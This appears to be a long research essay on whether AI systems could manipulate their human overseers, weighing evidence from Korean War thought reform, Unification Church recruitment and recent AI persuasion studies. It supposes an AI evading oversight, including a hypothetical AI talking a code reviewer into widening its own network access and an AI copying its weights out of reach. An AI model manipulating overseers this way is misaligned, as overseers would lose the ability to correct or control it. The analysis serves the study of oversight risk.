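# What the record of coercive persuasion shows about AI manipulation of human overseers

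## What counts as successful persuasion

Companies and governments that use AI systems usually keep some decisions for people. For instance, an AI system may write a change to a company's software, but a person has to approve the change before it runs. An overseer is anyone whose approval, refusal or report can stop or correct an AI system. Overseers include programmers who review AI-written code, testers who look for dangerous behaviour before a model's release, security analysts who read alerts about a running system, and managers who decide which files, accounts and networks it may reach.

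Suppose an AI system is pursuing a goal its operators would reject and needs a human approval it should not get. It could look for a technical way around the person, or it could ask for the approval and argue for it. How likely is it to persuade the person? The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists the manipulation of human operators among seven warning signs that people may be losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen called influence over a person a weak link in many other risks. One of her examples was the removal of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from its developer's control.

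Part of an overseer's job is to say no. A member of the public who discusses a tax proposal with a chatbot may have no firm view and loses little by changing sides. A safety tester has training, colleagues, written rules, a salary and often a personal conviction that careless approvals are dangerous. These should make the tester harder to persuade, but they may also give a persuader something to work with, since a person who cares about protecting customers might bend a rule if that seemed to be the way to protect them. The useful evidence therefore concerns determined persuasion of committed people, and how often it succeeds depends a good deal on how success is defined.

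### Manipulation, coercion and plain argument

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, either by misrepresenting the facts or by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. The study treats coercion separately because coercion works by forcibly narrowing a person's choices.

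Gausen says an AI system has influenced someone when it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Defining influence by its result is more practical for counting failures of oversight than defining it by its means, because granting a dangerous permission is a failure even if the overseer heard only true statements. The means still matter for defences, because a colleague can more easily check a false claim than notice what a true but one-sided account leaves out.

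Coercive persuasion is an extreme case of persuasion under pressure. The term comes from the psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed American prisoners on their release after the Korean War and later studied American civilians whom the Chinese Communists had imprisoned. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, preferred it to the popular word "brainwashing", which suggested that interrogators could empty a mind and refill it. The civilians underwent unusually intense and prolonged persuasion, involving real argument and a real clash of beliefs, in a situation they could not leave. They were, in the book's phrase, "coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". An overseer who can end a session with an AI system and go home is not in that position, however forceful the system's arguments are.

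### Compliance and conversion

Compliance means doing what the persuader asks, whether or not one believes in it. Conversion means adopting the persuader's beliefs as one's own, so that they last after the pressure ends. Experiments from the 1950s showed that the two don't always occur together. Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) describes a study from his doctoral work in which seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinion, then wrote essays giving their views. He used the instructions and the promise of an attractive reward to push one group hard to side with the message, and left another group much freer. The pupils under pressure complied more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group had changed their minds more.

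In a later experiment he played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker seemed to have power over things the listener needed, to be attractive, to be credible, or to be none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers to one, another only reminded them of the speaker, and the last did neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed changed attitudes only when the speaker would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed the change whenever the questionnaire kept the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

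Kelman named the three processes compliance, identification and internalisation. His "compliance" is a little narrower than the definition above, since it covers only people who give way to gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. Conversion requires internalisation. Identification falls between the two, because the person's belief changes but still depends on a relationship or a group. Kelman developed this category partly by thinking about religious converts and about thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of confession, group criticism and re-education. Some people who look converted while they are in a group would fail the test of lasting, because they would not keep the belief after leaving.

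Agreement that disappears when the conversation ends may be enough for an AI system that needs one signature, but it is of little use to a missionary.

### One act, continued cooperation, lasting conversion

Successful persuasion can have three outcomes, each harder to achieve than the last. The first is a single improper act, such as an approval that the rules forbid. The second is continued cooperation, in which the overseer keeps helping despite second thoughts, conversations with colleagues and the passage of time. The third is lasting conversion, in which the overseer comes to share the persuader's aims and keeps them after contact stops.

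An AI system can persuade someone to bypass a safeguard without changing what she believes about the safeguard or the system. In an invented example, Maria reviews code at a payments company, where any change that widens an AI system's network access needs two signatures. On a Friday evening the system truthfully reports that customers cannot log in, that a change to its own access would let it fix the fault, and that the second reviewer is on a plane. Maria is tired and wants people to be able to log in, so she signs alone. She trusts the system no more than before, and she still believes in the two-signature rule as much as she did that morning and would defend it on Monday.

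Suppose similar requests arrive over the next six weeks and Maria keeps signing alone, partly because refusing would draw attention to the first lapse. This is continued cooperation, and it still doesn't require conversion. She would be a convert if she came to believe that the system should set its own access, argued for this in meetings, and still believed it after moving to another company.

Anyone who keeps cooperating has also complied once, so the share of people who keep cooperating can never exceed the share who comply at least once. Converts don't always comply, since a person may come to share the persuader's beliefs without ever being asked to act. Outcomes that are harder to achieve also aren't always more harmful. If an overseer's approval lets an AI system copy itself somewhere its developer can't reach, that one act does all the damage, and the overseer's sound views afterward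 won't undo it.

In the prison camps of the Korean War, some American soldiers cooperated with their captors without adopting their beliefs. Schein and colleagues report that indoctrination in the camps was not very effective, but the captors' control over the prisoners' social life was. Much of the collaboration that alarmed the American public came from men whose politics had not changed. If brainwashing means "genuine, extensive, and lasting" change in someone who resists it, their book argues, then only the small number of American civilians imprisoned on the Chinese mainland qualify. Confessions and signs of conversion are poor evidence of such change. The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* says that thought reform made it very difficult for a prisoner not to produce some sort of confession and, where the situation demanded it, some evidence of conversion.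 How much the prisoners had accepted was still disputed.

Experiments with AI persuaders need sorting in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, then asked for a commitment in principle, and then for one involving money. These measures together are more informative than a belief scale alone. But neither a change in belief nor a commitment of money would count as conversion here, because a belief reported minutes after a chat may not last, and committing money on the spot is a single act.

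### Out of how many?

Measuring success also requires the number of people exposed to an attempt, because a count of successes means almost nothing without it. Recruitment to the Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, is an example. In the 1970s, many Western parents believed that the movement brainwashed their children. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of the sociologist Eileen Barker's book on the movement, reports her finding that 4 percent of people who volunteered for a two-day workshop were full-time members two years later.

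Forty recruits out of 1,000 guests is 4 percent, but that rate covers only people who had already agreed to come. Richardson points out in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that most people whom new religious movements approach ignore or rebuff the recruiter. A rate for the whole effort would have to include them, but no reliable count of them seems to exist. If, hypothetically, recruiters had to speak to 50,000 people to fill those 1,000 places, the same 40 recruits would be 0.08 percent of the people approached.

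Someone could instead compare the 40 with current membership. Sexton puts full-time membership in Britain at about 500, which gives 8 percent. This measures the size of one batch of recruits relative to the membership, not the recruiters' success rate, though it makes them look more successful. It would also rise if older members left. The membership total is uncertain too. Eileen Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, puts British membership in the late 1970s and 1980s at a few hundred at most and explains that totals were inflated partly because converts were more likely to be counted than defectors. With 300 members instead of 500, the 8 percent becomes 13, although the recruiters have persuaded nobody new.

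Survey sample sizes can also be mistaken for recruitment figures. *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, a catalogue entry by Field, records that Barker's questionnaires of 1978 and 1979 covered 1,621 workshop applicants, 217 attenders and 224 members. These counts do not come from following one set of people from application to membership, so dividing the members by the attenders would give an impossible recruitment rate of more than 100 percent.

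Counting only those who stayed has a similar effect. Richardson reports that more than 57,000 young people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but that it had about 3,000 adult members when he wrote, roughly one for every nineteen people who had joined. A visitor who met only the members would see devotion everywhere and miss the many who had left. Interviews with former members can mislead in the other direction. Eileen Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, warns that people whose families had them "deprogrammed", or held by force until they renounced the group, gave considerably more damning accounts than people who had left on their own.

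The success rate of AI persuasion depends on which overseers are counted and how. A code reviewer has to read what the AI system writes, and so is more like a workshop guest than a passer-by who can keep walking. But the guest chose to come out of curiosity about the persuader's message, and the reviewer did not. The rate also depends on whether we count requests or overseers. An overseer who turns down 99 improper requests and grants the hundredth has failed on 1 percent of requests, but would be counted as a failure if we counted every overseer who ever gave way.

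A count of successful persuasion should also exclude cases where overseers would have approved the wrong thing without being persuaded, out of haste or a misreading. Akbulut and colleagues account for this by giving a control group static information cards instead of a conversation, then measuring how much further the conversation moves people. The cards favor one side, as the conversation does, so the comparison isolates the effect of the dialogue. Historical cases almost never include such a control group.

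### Why the evidence is historical

The best evidence would be a trial in which an AI system spent weeks trying to talk working overseers into approvals with serious consequences. No such trial appears to have been published, partly for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment on people, so they used low-level harm as an indicator instead. Their nine studies involved 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms in Britain, the United States and India. Those outside the control group talked with a model about public policy, finance or health for at least five exchanges. Google DeepMind (2026) cautions that behaviour in such a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

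Longer trials have begun, including one Gausen describes in which 3,500 people used AI systems over a month. But that trial studied emotional attachment to the AI, and no participant was guarding anything. Gausen also argues that influence builds up with repeated exposure and depends on the person and the setting. If so, a short conversation with a crowd-worker is weak evidence about a security analyst who has worked with the same system for a year. Unlike the trials, the historical record includes interrogators, recruiters and spymasters who worked on people for months or years, with prison, family or career at stake and no ethics board to restrict their methods.

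The main weakness of relying on past cases is that none exactly matches an AI trying to persuade its overseers, and how much carries over is disputed. The older cases are American and other prisoners of the Chinese Communists in the 1950s, recruits to the Unification Church, vetted government staff who became spies, and employees whom testers tried to trick with deceptive calls and emails. The persuaders in these cases were all human, and several had holds over their targets, such as a locked cell or a communal household, that an AI system in an office would not have. The remaining cases are experiments in which the persuader was an AI, but the people in them were seldom committed to refusing it.

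## Prisoners of the Chinese Communists in the 1950s

Chinese and North Korean forces captured 7,190 American servicemen during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. In the same years, the Chinese police arrested several hundred European and American missionaries, doctors, students and business people on the mainland. Both groups underwent some version of thought reform. The Chinese Communist Party had developed thought reform over two decades among its own members and captured Nationalist soldiers, its opponents in China's civil war. After taking power in 1949, the party extended it to the whole population.

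Some captured Americans made broadcasts for the enemy, and some civilian prisoners crossed into Hong Kong on their release insisting that they really had been spies and had deserved prison. Many in the West assumed that the Communists had a powerful new weapon against the mind. The CIA review of Schein's book found no evidence that psychologists or other scientists played a significant part in planning the methods, which the party seems to have developed by trial and error as it needed them. If ordinary social pressure produced these results, other persuaders could use it too, so the details matter to anyone worried about AI manipulating human overseers.

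### The prisoner-of-war camps

Most American soldiers expected their captors to torture or kill them. *Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) reports that the Chinese instead greeted many of them with an outstretched hand and congratulated them on their liberation. The captors then explained their "lenient policy". They said that capitalists had tricked the prisoners into fighting, so China would treat them as misguided people rather than enemies, provided that they studied and showed their sincerity by cooperating. Men who refused could expect harsh treatment and might never go home. *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity* (Biderman) reports that very few former prisoners had seriously considered the possibility of capture.

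Prisoners struggled to stay alive through the first winter. *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, 1955) reports that 2,730 Americans died in captivity, 38 percent of those captured. The Chinese blamed American bombing for the lack of food and medicine, and gave more of both to prisoners who seemed willing to cooperate.

In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the survivors to permanent camps and began breaking up every group the men had formed. They separated the officers from the other prisoners, and later the sergeants and corporals as well, and put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of the squads. They banned any activity they had not organised themselves, including religious services, and removed anyone who emerged as a leader. They also recruited informers and often let prisoners know that they had heard about their private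 conversations, so that nobody could be sure he could trust even his best friend. During an interrogation a man might see military information in another prisoner's handwriting. He usually did not know that the Chinese already had the information and had perhaps just made the other man copy it from a manual.

The Chinese also controlled news from home. They delivered only letters that contained bad news or nothing important, and told men who asked about missing mail that none had come, which suggested that their families had abandoned them. Prisoners had to include peace propaganda in their letters home.

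Interrogators made most prisoners write an account of their lives, and then usually a longer one. According to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, they could accuse a man of lying over the slightest discrepancy, and he might discover that he had written a confession of some kind. The captors could also use a trivial commitment against a man months later. Most men had to sign a long list of camp rules soon after they arrived. Someone who later spat in the wrong place could end up in the commandant's office on a serious charge, which he could settle only by criticising himself in front of his company. The men usually slipped in enough slang to make the self-criticism ridiculous, but Schein thinks the performance still affected those who had to watch.

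Prisoners who cooperated got fresh fruit, cigarettes and extra rations. The camp newspapers offered food as a prize for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. A prisoner the Chinese classed as a "progressive" could wear a peace dove on his lapel, move about more freely and have normal company again. The company may have been the most valuable reward. Prisoners who resisted got less food and medicine, and the Chinese sent those who kept resisting to separate compounds to do hard labour.

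The open attempt to change the prisoners' politics was much cruder. Prisoners had to attend daily lectures, and one lecturer told his American audience that very few of them owned cars. Peace appealed to the prisoners more, and men with no interest in Communism signed peace petitions.

Most prisoners withdrew into themselves, did what they had to do to survive, and tried to avoid helping the propaganda effort. But a man who withdrew could not talk over his decisions with anyone, so he lost the best check on his own judgement. Schein attributes much of the collaboration to this. Prisoners often didn't see how the Chinese would use a statement, or how disloyal it would look at home. An overseer who deals with an AI system alone could make the same kind of mistake.

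### The civilian prisons

A soldier in a camp at least had other Americans around him. In the most developed form of thought reform, practised mainly in one prison in Peking, a Westerner shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in reforming themselves. The police usually gave him no charges and treated him as guilty from his arrest, so he first had to work out what his crime was. He could always find one, because the authorities counted as a crime anything that might have harmed the Chinese people, even unintentionally.

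The prisoner got no mail and saw only Communist newspapers. Interrogations broke up his sleep. If he did not seem to be trying, guards might chain his ankles and manacle his hands behind his back, and he needed his cellmates' help to eat and relieve himself. The cellmates believed he was guilty and thought the whole cell would advance if he confessed. Around the clock, for weeks or months, they reviled him, hit him and treated him only as a criminal, never as a doctor or a missionary.

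The prisoners' accusers also made moral arguments. They pointed out to priests that the missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys, and they treated taking up too much room while asleep as evidence of selfishness. The CIA review suggests that Westerners were least prepared for moral attacks from earnest, dedicated people who appealed to many of their own ideals. A prisoner with no interest in being good would have been harder to influence this way.

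The officials wanted the prisoner to see his actual behaviour as criminal, not to invent a confession. A letter about a trip through farmland became economic intelligence for the United States, and conversations with embassy staff about student morale became material for psychological warfare. The prisoner might rewrite his confession half a dozen times before the officials accepted it. Once he started to confess in this way, his cellmates became warm and helpful, and his isolation ended. A court then usually sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by expulsion from China.

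### Three explanations

Schein explains what happened in the prisons with a model of change in stages. In the first, unfreezing, exhaustion, isolation and humiliation make a person ready to change by wearing away what holds his beliefs in place, such as his friendships and his view of himself as a decent man. In the second, changing, he finds a way out of an unbearable situation by identifying with a cellmate who seems to have found one, and he begins to judge his own past by that cellmate's standards. Schein's full model adds a third stage, refreezing, in which the change either settles or fades. For the change to last, the new beliefs have to fit the person's other values and the people around him have to support them, and an American who went home lost that support almost at once.

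In this account, the prisoner's cellmates were the main influence on him. In a group of several, usually one could see through any particular excuse, and one was enough like the prisoner for him to identify with. Schein even calls the unanimous opinion of several other people virtually impossible to resist. He cites experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, but they found a weaker effect. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several of his confederates all gave the same wrong answer. His subjects went along with the group about a third of the time, and around a quarter of them never did.

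The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former prisoners in Hong Kong, put more weight on the environment as a whole. He considered control of communication its basic feature. This control covered everything people read, heard and said to each other, and was meant to extend to their private thoughts. The group divided the world into pure and impure by a standard that nobody could meet, so everyone had something to feel guilty about. Confession relieved the guilt and supplied material for the next accusation. Stock phrases cut arguments short, and the doctrine took precedence over a person's own experience when the two conflicted. Lifton thought that guilt and shame made prisoners open to the reformers' influence. How far a prisoner changed depended less on his personality type than on how secure his sense of himself was.

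Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, tried to answer the narrower question of why prisoners of war made false confessions and took part in propaganda. In their account, hunger, illness and fatigue produced debility. Dependency came from needing the captor for food, sleep and company. Dread covered the fear of death, of injury, of never going home, and even of failing to satisfy the interrogator.

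In their analysis, this combination makes any relief extremely valuable but does not produce a confession by itself. The captor can then grant relief when the prisoner says the right thing. Relief came irregularly, which made it more effective. Laboratory experiments had shown that behaviour rewarded occasionally and unpredictably persists even after the rewards stop. Irregular relief also kept the prisoner hopeful, which mattered to the captors because a man who sank into complete apathy no longer responded to anything. For a prisoner in isolation, even threats and harangues could be rewarding, because they were a form of human contact.

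Farber and colleagues reached this explanation by applying learning theory to reports about prisoners, without experimenting on captives. It does fit what happened after the men returned home. They argue that the men acted out of character in the camps because the familiar cues for loyalty were gone, and that they tended to act and feel as they had before once those cues were restored. They also conclude that a prisoner who reaches an extreme state of debility, dependency and dread, and survives, probably cannot resist indefinitely. This conclusion is about compliance, whereas Schein and Lifton were mostly trying to explain the much rarer cases in which beliefs changed.

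### What the American soldiers did

The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War found that only a handful of American prisoners kept absolute silence under military interrogation, and that nearly all gave more than the name, rank, number and date of birth that the rules allowed. Estimates of how many "collaborated" ran from 10 to 70 percent, depending on the definition. Schein considers these figures meaningless because the term was so vague and the men themselves had trouble telling what counted as collaboration.

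Julius Segal made the most careful attempt to sort them. His team at the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which George Washington University ran under contract to the Army, went through the records of 3,323 Army returnees. He classed 15 percent as participators, men recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge, and 5 percent as resisters, men who had either been recommended for a decoration or committed at least two distinct acts of resistance. The other 80 percent were in the middle, with little against them or with conflicting reports.

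| Outcome | Number or share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one act of collaboration | 10 to 70 percent, depending on definition (Schein) | American prisoners |
| Undue cooperation with the enemy | 15 percent (Segal, in Farber and colleagues) | Army returnees |
| Chargeable with a serious offence | 192, or 4 percent (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War) | 4,428 returnees from all services |
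| Signed a false germ-warfare confession | 38, or 49 percent (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War) | 78 men under duress |
| Active resistance | 5 percent (Segal) | Army returnees |
| Refused to go home | 21, or 0.5 percent (Farber and colleagues) | About 4,450 survivors |

Segal's 15 percent comes to about 500 soldiers, far more than the 192 men from all services whom investigators finally thought chargeable. The two figures differ because they use different thresholds and come from different stages of the investigation. By July 1955 courts-martial had convicted six men, and 112 cases were still pending.

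Segal then compared 238 participators, 203 men from the middle group and 138 resisters. Age, education, religion, rank and length of service did not distinguish the participators from the resisters. Participators had faced less physical pressure than resisters. More than three-quarters of them had experienced few or no threats and little or no abuse, and only 3 percent had suffered severe mistreatment. The resisters were treated worst, because the Chinese mistreated men for resisting. Rewards were a better guide to who collaborated. The promise of them influenced 92 percent of participators and had no effect on 90 percent of resisters. Some of that gap may be circular, because accepting favours was part of what gave a man a bad record. Still, the Chinese seem to have obtained most of the serious collaboration in exchange for some food, some cigarettes and a better position in the camp.

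The middle group tended to have less education and military experience, and to be alone more often. They got through by attracting little attention from either side. That record would look respectable in a prison camp but would be less reassuring in an overseer, whose job requires actively refusing at the right moment.

False confessions took far more pressure to obtain. In February 1952 the Communist governments began a worldwide campaign accusing the United States of dropping germ weapons on Korea, and the Chinese pressured captured airmen to make supporting statements. Many spent long periods in isolation. Of the 78 men counted by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, 38 signed confessions. The committee's best explanation for why some men resisted was loyalty within units that had served together for years, but this came from observations of prisoners generally, not from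 a comparison of the airmen who signed with those who didn't. The Chinese sent several signers around the camps to lecture on what they had supposedly done, and the lectures usually made a big impression. Signing also put a man in more danger, since his captors could then call him a war criminal and deny him the protection of the Geneva Conventions.

The number of prisoners who stayed behind, 21, is a poor measure of conversion, though it is the one usually used. The committee believed that few of the 21 were sincere Communists. Some had been accused of informing on fellow prisoners, which gave them another reason to stay. A sincere convert might also have gone home because he missed his family. Schein reports virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war, and the numbers are consistent with that.

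All these figures come from survivors, who had reasons to shape what they said. The government paid returnees special compensation for their time in captivity but withheld it from anyone who had willingly helped the enemy. The services brought no case to court-martial where they found evidence of duress, so men under suspicion had reason to report it, and informers had the most to hide. Farber and colleagues add that even honest returnees gave vague and inconsistent accounts, partly because they no longer felt as they had in the camp and could not easily recall why they had acted as they did. Deaths may also distort the figures. Participators came home healthier than resisters, although they had been no fitter when captured, so some resisters may have died because they resisted. Most deaths occurred before the permanent camps opened, however, which limits how much this could change the totals.

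The officials who compiled the numbers also had interests. The committee, whose report led to a military Code of Conduct for prisoners, set out to reassure the public that propaganda had not undermined the armed forces. Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, a review of Biderman's book *March to Calumny*, reports his argument that certain military officials instead released grossly exaggerated estimates of collaboration to show that the Army needed more discipline. Biderman thought the American prisoners in Korea had behaved about as well as prisoners generally do.

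### What became of the civilians

Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Americans and Europeans went through the full process in a Chinese prison. Most of the others were held in less efficient prisons, in solitary confinement, or with cellmates who had no more wish to reform than they did. For many, study and criticism became a daily chore. He says prisoners rarely went on professing Communist views and admitting to the same crimes after leaving China.

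Confession was much more common. Lifton studied 25 Westerners whom the Chinese had expelled, 13 of them clergy, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through thought reform in universities. All 25 Westerners had made incriminating confessions, after between two days and several weeks. A French doctor who had practised in China for 20 years described wholly imaginary espionage two days after his arrest. An Italian priest who had expected his arrest and resolved to say nothing false lasted two weeks. But Schein, writing about Western prisoners in general, says that many left China apparently without making any damaging confession. Lifton's 25 out of 25 therefore can't be the rate for all Western prisoners, though it is probably a fair picture of what determined Chinese jailers could extract.

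Schein and colleagues instead looked for Americans who had faced the full force of thought reform in prison and had either changed or successfully resisted. They interviewed 15 people three to five years afterward, and they state that the sample was not representative. Choosing people with both outcomes is a sensible way to study how change happens, but we can't use the sample to estimate how often people changed.

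The Americans who had seemed converted when they reached Hong Kong later diverged in their views. Several came to wonder how they could ever have believed what they had said. Others kept moving between sympathy for the Communists and sympathy for the West. Several still believed that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, and they tried to live by the ethical principles they had taken from prison even when this met with hostility at home. Schein gives no numbers for any of these groups. Thought reform therefore did change some people for years, but they were a fraction of a very small group, whose captors had controlled nearly every hour of their lives for three to five years.

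The prisoners who changed also seem to have been unusual. Schein thinks that genuine change required both a predisposed prisoner and a highly effective prison. Some prisoners had come to China unsure of their own values. Those who had seen the orderly Communist takeover of Peking were more willing to trust the lenient policy than those who had seen the violence of land reform in the countryside.

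### Chinese soldiers on thought reform

Conversion was rare among foreigners, but it may have been more common among the Chinese, for whom the party had designed the programme. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) analysed HumRRO interviews with Chinese prisoners of war in Korea about their time in the Chinese army before capture. Many had served the Nationalists until the Communists captured them and put them into Communist units.

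Indoctrination usually began with meetings to "speak bitterness", at which former Nationalist soldiers described what they had suffered under their old officers. Men who had not suffered had to sympathise with those who had. Daily lectures and discussions followed, and everyone had to speak. If a soldier would not accept a point, the instructors assigned someone of about his own intelligence to explain it, and if that failed they sent someone cleverer. Most units held a criticism meeting every evening to go over each man's remarks, moods and even dreams. One soldier said that a political officer had shot a man in his company for crying out during a nightmare about a cat.

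Nearly all the men outwardly agreed. Few needed punishment more than once, and most never needed it, because they worked out what to say and said it. Some who reported never having believed any of it had successful careers in the Communist army. Those who disagreed often worked harder than the believers to avoid suspicion, and the researchers found no sign that their private opposition harmed the army. The men also felt remarkably little guilt. When asked why they had said what they did, they answered that they had to, and it did not seem to occur to them that anyone would want further justification.

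The prisoners gave way most easily on abstract matters, and few much minded affirming a theory of history. Those who had fought the Japanese themselves minded more when they had to say that the Nationalists had never done so, and prisoners minded most when they had to confess to personal faults or crimes. One former Nationalist officer was pressured into writing to his old soldiers to urge them to accept the Communist programme. He was sure they knew he had been forced to write the letter, but it still destroyed the trust between them, and he felt he could no longer have organised them to resist. The Communists got what they needed from him, even though the coercion made him hate them more.

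Some men had believed sincerely, at least at first. A few of these turned against the party only when it affected their own lives, for example by executing their parents. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi also acknowledge that their sample left out both extremes. The strongest resisters had probably died or gone to labour camps before reaching Korea, and the most devoted Communists would have died fighting rather than be captured. The men were speaking to American interviewers while in American custody, so those who hoped to avoid returning to China had good reason to say they had never believed. This weakens the evidence about belief more than the evidence about conformity, since even the men who chose to go back described the same pressure to agree.

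### The refusal to go home

When the war ended, about 14,000 of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners refused repatriation and went to Nationalist-governed Taiwan. Only 21 Americans stayed with the Communists, so the American side appears to have been far more persuasive. The United States presented the Chinese prisoners' refusal as a free choice, while China and North Korea said the prisoners had been coerced in the camps.

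Many of the 14,000 had been Nationalist soldiers, so going to Taiwan did not require a conversion. Others feared punishment in China for having surrendered. Anti-Communist prisoners ran many of the Chinese compounds, where they beat men who wanted to go home, tattooed some with anti-Communist slogans and killed others. Communist prisoners organised too. According to HistoryNet, American and Korean counterintelligence warned that the North Korean prisoners included a large group of Communist militants capable of violent resistance. Historians still disagree about how many men would have chosen differently without intimidation.

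The HumRRO findings make the case of the 14,000 harder to interpret. If these soldiers had learned to agree with whichever organisation controlled them, agreement inside an anti-Communist compound was weak evidence of what they believed. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi saw a practical use for this tendency, and suggested that encouraging or permitting organised anti-Communist groups among prisoners would make indoctrination more effective and increase the number willing to help American forces.

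### Did the programme fail?

The Chinese programme failed as a way of making Communists out of foreigners. Schein doubts that the handful of people it changed in the civilian prisons made it a dangerous weapon, given the enormous effort behind it. Its deeper effect on the Chinese is harder to judge. Visitors saw massive conformity, and the programme appealed strongly to many serious young people. But a burst of criticism followed when Mao invited it in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, and defectors said that study and self-criticism had become superficial.

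Schein thinks that the Chinese mainly wanted propaganda from the camps in Korea, not converts, and indoctrinated their prisoners because the Red Army did so routinely. By that standard they did well. They obtained petitions, essays and broadcasts from men who disagreed with them, embarrassed the United States in front of the world, and ran the camps with few guards. To accuse the United States of germ warfare, they needed only some airmen to confess, and 38 did. Another 40 refused, which showed that it was possible to hold out, but the Chinese could leave them out of the newsreels.

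## Joining and leaving the Unification Church

The Chinese police decided when a prisoner slept, whom he talked to and when he went home. The Unification Church had no such power over the young Westerners it tried to recruit in the 1970s, yet it asked for a far larger commitment than a signed confession. Full-time members, whom the public called Moonies, gave up promising careers, lived communally and spent long days selling flowers on the street. They also agreed to marry partners Moon had picked, some of whom shared no language with them.

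Researchers have measured the Unification Church's success better than that of any other group that used intense persuasion without imprisonment. Those who studied thought reform could interview only people who had already been through it, but Barker counted people as they arrived at a workshop in London and checked two years later who was still in the Church.

A member of the church asked Barker whether she would like to study the movement, after he heard that another sociologist was about to give a paper based on press reports and one disaffected former member. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that it took about two years to agree terms. She wanted independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She gave questionnaires to members and to control groups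 outside the movement, and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979.

She used the control groups to check whether the people who joined were unusual. According to Sexton, she found that members in the West were mostly middle-class and in their twenties, and that nothing strongly distinguished them as suggestible. A happy childhood seemed, if anything, to make joining more likely. The clearest difference was what they said they had wanted from life when the church first approached them. Many members chose the answer "'Something' but did not know what".

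That answer suggests that recruiters did best with people who were already looking for something. But members gave it after they had joined, and people tend to describe their conversion more selectively as time passes. The same problem affects *The "Moonies"* (Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues, 1979), which reports the results of a 216-item questionnaire given to a representative sample of 237 members. Members reported having felt much more distress before their conversion than after it. They may have been unhappy people who found relief, or they may have learned in the group to think of their old lives as unhappy.

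### A weekend at Camp K

In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent at a church camp in northern California. She pretended to be a young schoolteacher who had wandered in by chance. She had read about brainwashing and was watching for lack of sleep and protein, but she got up at about nine and ate three meals and two snacks a day. The members told her at the door who they were, and they joked about brainwashing.

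Each day had three lectures of an hour or more, with cheerful songs before and after. Galanti silently criticised the lectures, which she thought were at the level of eight-year-olds. She had more fun during the rest of the weekend, when she played volleyball and sang. When she mentioned that she liked to dance, everyone urged her to choreograph a number for the talent show. She had five minutes to teach it to 15 people. She thought the result was silly, but at least a dozen members told her how good it was.

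Galanti knew this sort of attention was a recruiting technique called "love bombing". When a member named Jane told her that she was one of the most open people Jane had ever met, Galanti recognised the technique and was pleased anyway. On Saturday evening everyone had to say what they had liked best about the day. Galanti had liked the volleyball best, but the others were naming lectures and a film about the church, and she did not want to look shallow, so she said she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people.

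Her opinion of the church's doctrine did not change. But she had grown fond of two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them, even though she knew they were trying to recruit her. When a friend who had once been a member picked her up, she said, "I had a great time. Remind me again what's so bad about the Moonies." She still knew about the church's abuses, but they had stopped seeming important. An overseer who has learned to expect only crude manipulation from an AI system might be disarmed in the same way.

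Another researcher fared worse, despite knowing the doctrine from two months of lunchtime lectures, opposing it, and loathing the church's politics. Two days into a week at the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, the researcher was seriously doubting beliefs held since the age of thirteen. Two personal accounts can't establish how common either reaction was, but they show that knowing what to expect did not guarantee protection.

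Guests had little chance to discuss their impressions with each other. Sexton reports that members never left a guest alone, allowed no time for reflection and withheld important information about the church. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who observed a workshop, saw that conversation outside the set themes was discouraged. At Camp K, Barker had to recount her dreams before breakfast so that members could interpret them.

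Some guests did not know whose workshop they were attending. Galanter concluded from conversations with members that deception had brought in about half of the new recruits in the early 1970s, and that recruiters around San Francisco generally concealed who they were. Sexton reports that 18 percent of American members admitted they had not realised which church they were joining until after they had joined.

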